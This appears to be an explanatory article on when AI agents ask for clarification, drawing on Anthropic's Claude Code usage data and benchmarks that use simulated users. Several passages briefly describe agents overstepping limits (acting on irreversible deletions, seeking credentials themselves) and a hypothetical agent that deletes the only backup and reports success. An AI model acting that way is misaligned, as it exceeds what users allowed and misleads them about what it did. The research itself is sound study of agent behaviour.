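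OpenAI's rules also let an agent make some progress without an answer. When uncertainty persists, the 2025 version permits reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoid significant unapproved risks. Under this rule, an agent could move the disputed orders and customer backups to an archive folder. This works only if the agent has thought of both readings and moving the files doesn't break something else, such as a recovery program that looks for them in their original location.

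OpenAI and Anthropic both want agents to be more careful when damage would be permanent, but current models don't reliably follow this rule. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents acted about as often when they couldn't undo a mistake as when the damage would be contained. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in those tests were small, so larger models may follow the rule better.

### How often Claude Code asks

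The most detailed public evidence on how often agents ask for clarification in everyday use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, grouped by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its own stops were more frequent than their interruptions and increased faster with complexity.

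Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, asking more when it has more reason to be unsure. The length of the tasks could also explain much of the increase. An agent with a fixed 5% chance of asking at each decision would ask at least one question in 23% of tasks with five decisions and 49% of tasks with 13, so its rate would more than double without any calibration. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to compare questions per decision, or check whether the questions concern the decisions where the agent is most often wrong.

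Anthropic warns against reading too much into the result because Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and because product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before changing anything, may affect its behaviour. The first two concerns fit HiL-Bench's finding that agents with a tool for asking questions often use it badly.

### Why Claude Code stops

The researchers drew a different sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions to find out why work stopped. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Claude classified the reasons and grouped similar ones, and the researchers edited some of the groups. The table shows the most common reasons Claude stopped itself.

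| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about unclear requests, but underspecification probably caused more of them, possibly many more. If an agent worked out which backups each meaning of "old" would delete and then showed the user both lists, that stop could be counted as offering a choice between approaches. The share can't be estimated more closely from these categories, because some choices between approaches will come from complete requests that have several good solutions.

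More than a fifth of the stops were for diagnostic information, which the user may be able to get more easily than the agent, for example by checking whether a page looks right on their own phone. Another 12% were for credentials or access, which an agent usually shouldn't try to find for itself. Stopping to request access delays the work, but it avoids the kind of overstepping that Zhang and colleagues observed.

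These figures are shares of the reasons Claude stopped, so they don't show how many requests were vague. Vague requests could be common and still make up a small share of its stops if Claude often failed to notice them.

### How users supervise it

Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when the user changed the requirements. The 32% includes cases where Claude should have asked for something, but also ordinary programming mistakes that no question would have prevented.

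Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

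This makes the agent's own questions more important. The harness's approval prompts stop the agent before it acts, while users often interrupt only after they have seen a mistake. Interrupting is enough if the mistake is in code the user can discard, but it is too late if the agent has permanently deleted a backup. A user who has switched off approvals therefore depends on the agent to ask first.

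In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The low share supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's approach of letting agents make many small decisions and having them ask mainly about the few that can't be undone. However, Claude classified each call in isolation, and some calls may have been simulations. Reversible mistakes can also do lasting harm if nobody notices them in time.

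Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, dating from October 2025 to April 2026, to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work. Expertise could affect how much an agent needs to ask, since an experienced programmer may write a fuller request and give more useful answers.

### Why usage data can't count missed questions

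Usage data can show what people ask agents to do, how they respond, and how behaviour changes as people gain experience. Test results can't show how often an agent needs a password in ordinary work or how often someone interrupts it, because the test designers choose how many gaps to put in each task and what a simulated user knows. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before release can't fully describe it. The large differences between harnesses in AM-Bench support this conclusion.

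But researchers can't calculate gap recall from usage data, because the logs record the questions an agent asked without listing the gaps in each request or the questions it should have asked.

Suppose an agent asks a necessary question in 100 of 1,000 sessions. If 150 sessions needed a question, the agent recognised the need in 67% of them. If 600 did, it recognised the need in only 17%, even though the log contains the same number of questions.

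Researchers can look for indirect signs that an agent should have asked a question, such as corrections, reversed changes and requirements that users add later. Liu and colleagues looked for these added requirements in real conversations. This method finds only the gaps that users noticed and mentioned. If an agent deletes the only backup of the orders database and reports success, the user may thank it and close the session. The loss would not appear in the session's record if nobody noticed it until months later, when someone needed to restore the database.

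Comparing sessions with and without questions wouldn't solve the problem either, because Claude Code asks more on complex tasks, which are also more likely to fail. Questions could therefore appear to make results worse even if they help. For a fairer assessment, someone who knows what the user wanted would need to review a random sample of sessions, including those in which the agent asked nothing. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from manually inspecting the underlying data, so they had to rely on Claude's classifications of its own sessions.

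## Do tests with simulated users predict behaviour with people?

Tests with simulated users only partly predict how agents behave with people. If a test fixes the wording of the request, it can show whether an agent notices missing information and what it asks first, because both happen before the user replies. Such tests are less reliable for measuring how much the answers help, because simulated users and people answer differently.

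Researchers use simulated users because having people answer agents' questions is expensive and slow. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.6 questions per HiL-Bench task, so running all 300 tasks three times would require roughly 4,100 answers for that model alone. A program can supply these answers in the same way for every agent.

Tests with simulated users usually assume that the user knows the answer, gives it at once and doesn't mind being asked. On the backups task, a real user may not know which files have newer copies, may be in a meeting, or may lose patience at the third question. HiL-Bench's scripted answers make all three assumptions, while AM-Bench leaves every question unanswered. In one setting, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their simulated user end a conversation, and had nine people judge whether they would have stopped there too. These people only read transcripts, so they may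 have underestimated the burden of answering the questions.

### How people differ from simulated users

In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in that role with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

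Simulated customers tended to volunteer more information than people did. In the paper's example, a simulator opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person asks for help with "a return under Sarah". An agent has to ask the person for details that the simulator has already supplied, so tests with simulated users can miss that an agent is poor at asking for information.

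Simulated users in programming tests can also make requests earlier than real users do. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with new agents. In 78% of replays, a simulator that had only a list of the user's goals asked for something earlier than the real user had. Their own simulator, which holds back each request until the conditions that prompted it arise, did this in 33% of replays. However, in 52% of replays it asked for work that the real user never requested.

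The choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also tested 18 of the tasks with people. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Chance could explain some of this difference, because a measured rate of zero cannot fall on a second test and there were only three tasks at each simulated success rate. The researchers blamed the user for 62% of the failed conversations they examined with people, compared with 40% of those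 with simulators. A simulated test can therefore draw attention to errors in how an agent carries out tasks when its main problem with people is failing to resolve misunderstandings.

A simulator that makes agents fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which simulators trained on real conversations made assistants appear to perform worse. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a model built to simulate users, it scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people, compared with 76 for the best general-purpose model. According to them, the agent succeeds less often with such simulators because the simulators struggle to follow complex instructions.

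### Which missing facts change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents ask for the missing facts that matter. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and an "operator", either a person or a simulator, has the missing facts.

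In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as the return deadline for vehicle 1, but today the deadline is 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but knowing this does not change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin of the first. Agents that understand what their plan depends on should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

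An optimisation program, called a solver, measures how much each hidden fact h matters:

Δ_h = min_x max{loss of plan x without h, loss of plan x with h}

A plan's loss is 1 if the plan is impossible to carry out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. Δ_h is the loss that the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether h holds. Unlike the value of information, it is based on the worst case and needs no probabilities. The solver calculates Δ_h once with the other hidden facts unknown and once with them known, and a fact is relevant if either result is above zero.

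A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, an updated price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so its Δ is zero. An updated price for maltose changes the best blend, so the agent should ask about it.

The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan and revise a rejected plan up to twice. The main score is based on the first plan, because an agent that asked nothing can still infer from a rejection that something is missing. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" yields no information. This prevents the agent from collecting every fact at once, but penalises a broad question that many real dispatchers would answer.

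### Calibrating a simulator on people

Tang and colleagues first had 19 people act as operators in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants weren't experts, so they received notes containing the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an uncalibrated simulator.

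However, people revealed slightly more facts per reply, and the agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people, compared with 49% with the uncalibrated simulator. After revisions, the plan was still unworkable in 8% of sessions with people and 6% with the simulator. The simulator made it harder for this agent to get the first plan right but easier to fix it.

The researchers used these sessions to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

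1. A program randomly chooses how to respond, using rates from nine of the participants. It decides whether to accept, reject, hint at or correct a plan, how many facts to reveal at most, and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

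CalOp, the calibrated simulator, left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, its average distance from people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the uncalibrated simulator. This probably overstates the improvement, because the comparison included the replies used for calibration and the researchers had also compared several earlier versions on the same data.

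There is less evidence that CalOp predicts an agent's results better than the uncalibrated simulator does. The agent's final plans had an average loss of 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the uncalibrated simulator. CalOp was closer to people, but the margins of error overlapped. The share of final plans that were optimal was 82% with people, 77% with CalOp and 83% with the uncalibrated simulator, so here the uncalibrated simulator was closer.

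Researchers also disagree about how to check a simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Methods adapted from four earlier studies detected six, five, six and none of the ten, and none of them detected the favouritism. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults. When they used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that behaved most like the original users did not rank agents most accurately.

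### What agents asked about

Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator. The first plan was unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when the agent received every hidden fact at the start. The last two columns of the table show the share of facts that each model learned before submitting its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
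|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of their irrelevant twins, so they only slightly favoured the facts that mattered. On 17 of the larger tasks, they showed no preference. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those 17, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

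This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the solver usually judges a fact by its actual value, which the agent doesn't know until it asks. If vehicle 2 had to return by 9:00 instead of 10:40, the plan might have changed, so asking about the return time could have been reasonable. The results are better evidence that agents fail to get the facts they need than that their other questions were foolish.

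The main finding holds with either simulator. In a separate test on 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable on 14 tasks with the uncalibrated simulator and 16 with CalOp. When the operator gave every fact at the start, the first plan was unworkable on one or two tasks.

### When the simulated user adds requirements

In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users wrote the requests as well as answering questions. Each of 74 web tasks appeared in its original wording and as rewritten by four invented people, such as a retired person on a modest income. GPT-5.6-terra played each user from a profile of 37 attributes. Average task completion across nine agents fell from 69% with the original requests to 44% with the rewritten ones.

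On information tasks, which involve finding and comparing material on live websites, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs with rewritten requests. On action tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay on a copy of a real site, the rate ranged from 3% to 54%.

Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement. Asking about a stated requirement can still be useful. On action tasks where the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked questions in 78% of runs, mostly to get confirmation. Those questions would lower an agent's question precision even though the user had requested the review.

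In 78% of its answers, the simulated user added details that weren't in the task, partly because its instructions tell it to answer as the person plausibly would when the task doesn't specify something. Real people also have preferences that no benchmark lists. But the tests still score the work against the original instruction, so an agent can lose points for doing what the user has just asked for. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent didn't ask and succeeded.

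The researchers also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On action tasks with the original, complete request, its completion rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five runs changed from success to failure, each after the simulated user added a constraint, and one changed from failure to success. This shows little about whether asking real users would do harm.

The simulated user in *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark of database questions, states no preference on any point that its hidden information doesn't settle. This keeps the scoring consistent, but it means the user has only the preferences its designers thought of.

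### How often do people ask?

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found that people don't always ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, which weakens the case for using their rate of asking as a target for agents. The study used 100 dialogues from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, in which an "architect" who can see a target structure tells a "builder" how to make it from coloured blocks.

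The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 40 ambiguous references, such as "the red end". Only one of those references was close to the subject of a later clarification question. Many of the references were harmless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without making clear what "that" was. Builders more often asked about missing details, such as the colour or direction of a row of blocks. They also often acted first and then checked with a question like "like that?"

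Language models asked about ambiguous references more often than the human builders did. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, while the builders asked about none. But the prompt required the models to ask if an instruction might be unclear, and the models were old, so this doesn't show that current agents are more careful than people.

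The builders' rate may not be right even for Minecraft. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead and later had to redo much of the work. Still, guessing is often reasonable in Minecraft, because a builder can remove a misplaced block in seconds.

The right clarification rate also depends on how well the user answers, so no single rate is correct for every user, even on the same task. In the original backups example, guessing has an expected loss of 3 and each question adds a loss of 1. If half of the questions get a useful reply, the agent needs two on average, for a loss of 2, so asking is better than guessing. If only a quarter do, it needs four on average, for a loss of 4, and guessing is better.

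### Which findings would survive real users

A finding from simulated users is more likely to hold with people if it doesn't depend on what the user says in reply. The table applies this criterion to results from earlier sections.

| Finding | What the simulated user contributes | Would it hold with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents often act without asking (AM-Bench, UnderSpecBench) | Nothing, because nobody answers | Probably, for similar requests |
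| Missing information lowers success (AM-Bench, LHAW) | Nothing in the runs without a user | Yes, though the size depends on the gaps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 finds more gaps when it can inspect the database (HiL-Bench) | It decides which questions deserve an answer | The direction probably would, but not the exact recall |
| Asking restores much of the lost success (LHAW) | It has every missing detail and answers at once | The direction probably would, but the gain could be smaller |
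| Agents pass 93% of ambiguous checkpoints after searching and asking (DiscoBench) | It always has the deciding clue | The rate would probably be lower |
| Agents fix 45% of reported problems in their next submission (TiGanEval) | It notices each problem and complains | Uncertain, because people may miss problems or explain them differently |

Rankings of agents may also differ between users. Kim and colleagues showed 16 users of coding agents how three agents performed in replays of the users' own sessions, and 14 users changed their initial ranking.

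The choice of simulator matters most in training, because its replies help determine what the model learns. Li and colleagues repeated their CIGAsk training with different simulated users. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions when GPT-4o played the user, 86% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 46% with a 3-billion-parameter one. In a check of eight cases, the 7-billion-parameter model's replies matched what the user was supposed to want in all eight, and the smaller model's in one. A model can thus learn to ask less if its simulated users are unhelpful, and it may learn to ask too much if they always know the answer.
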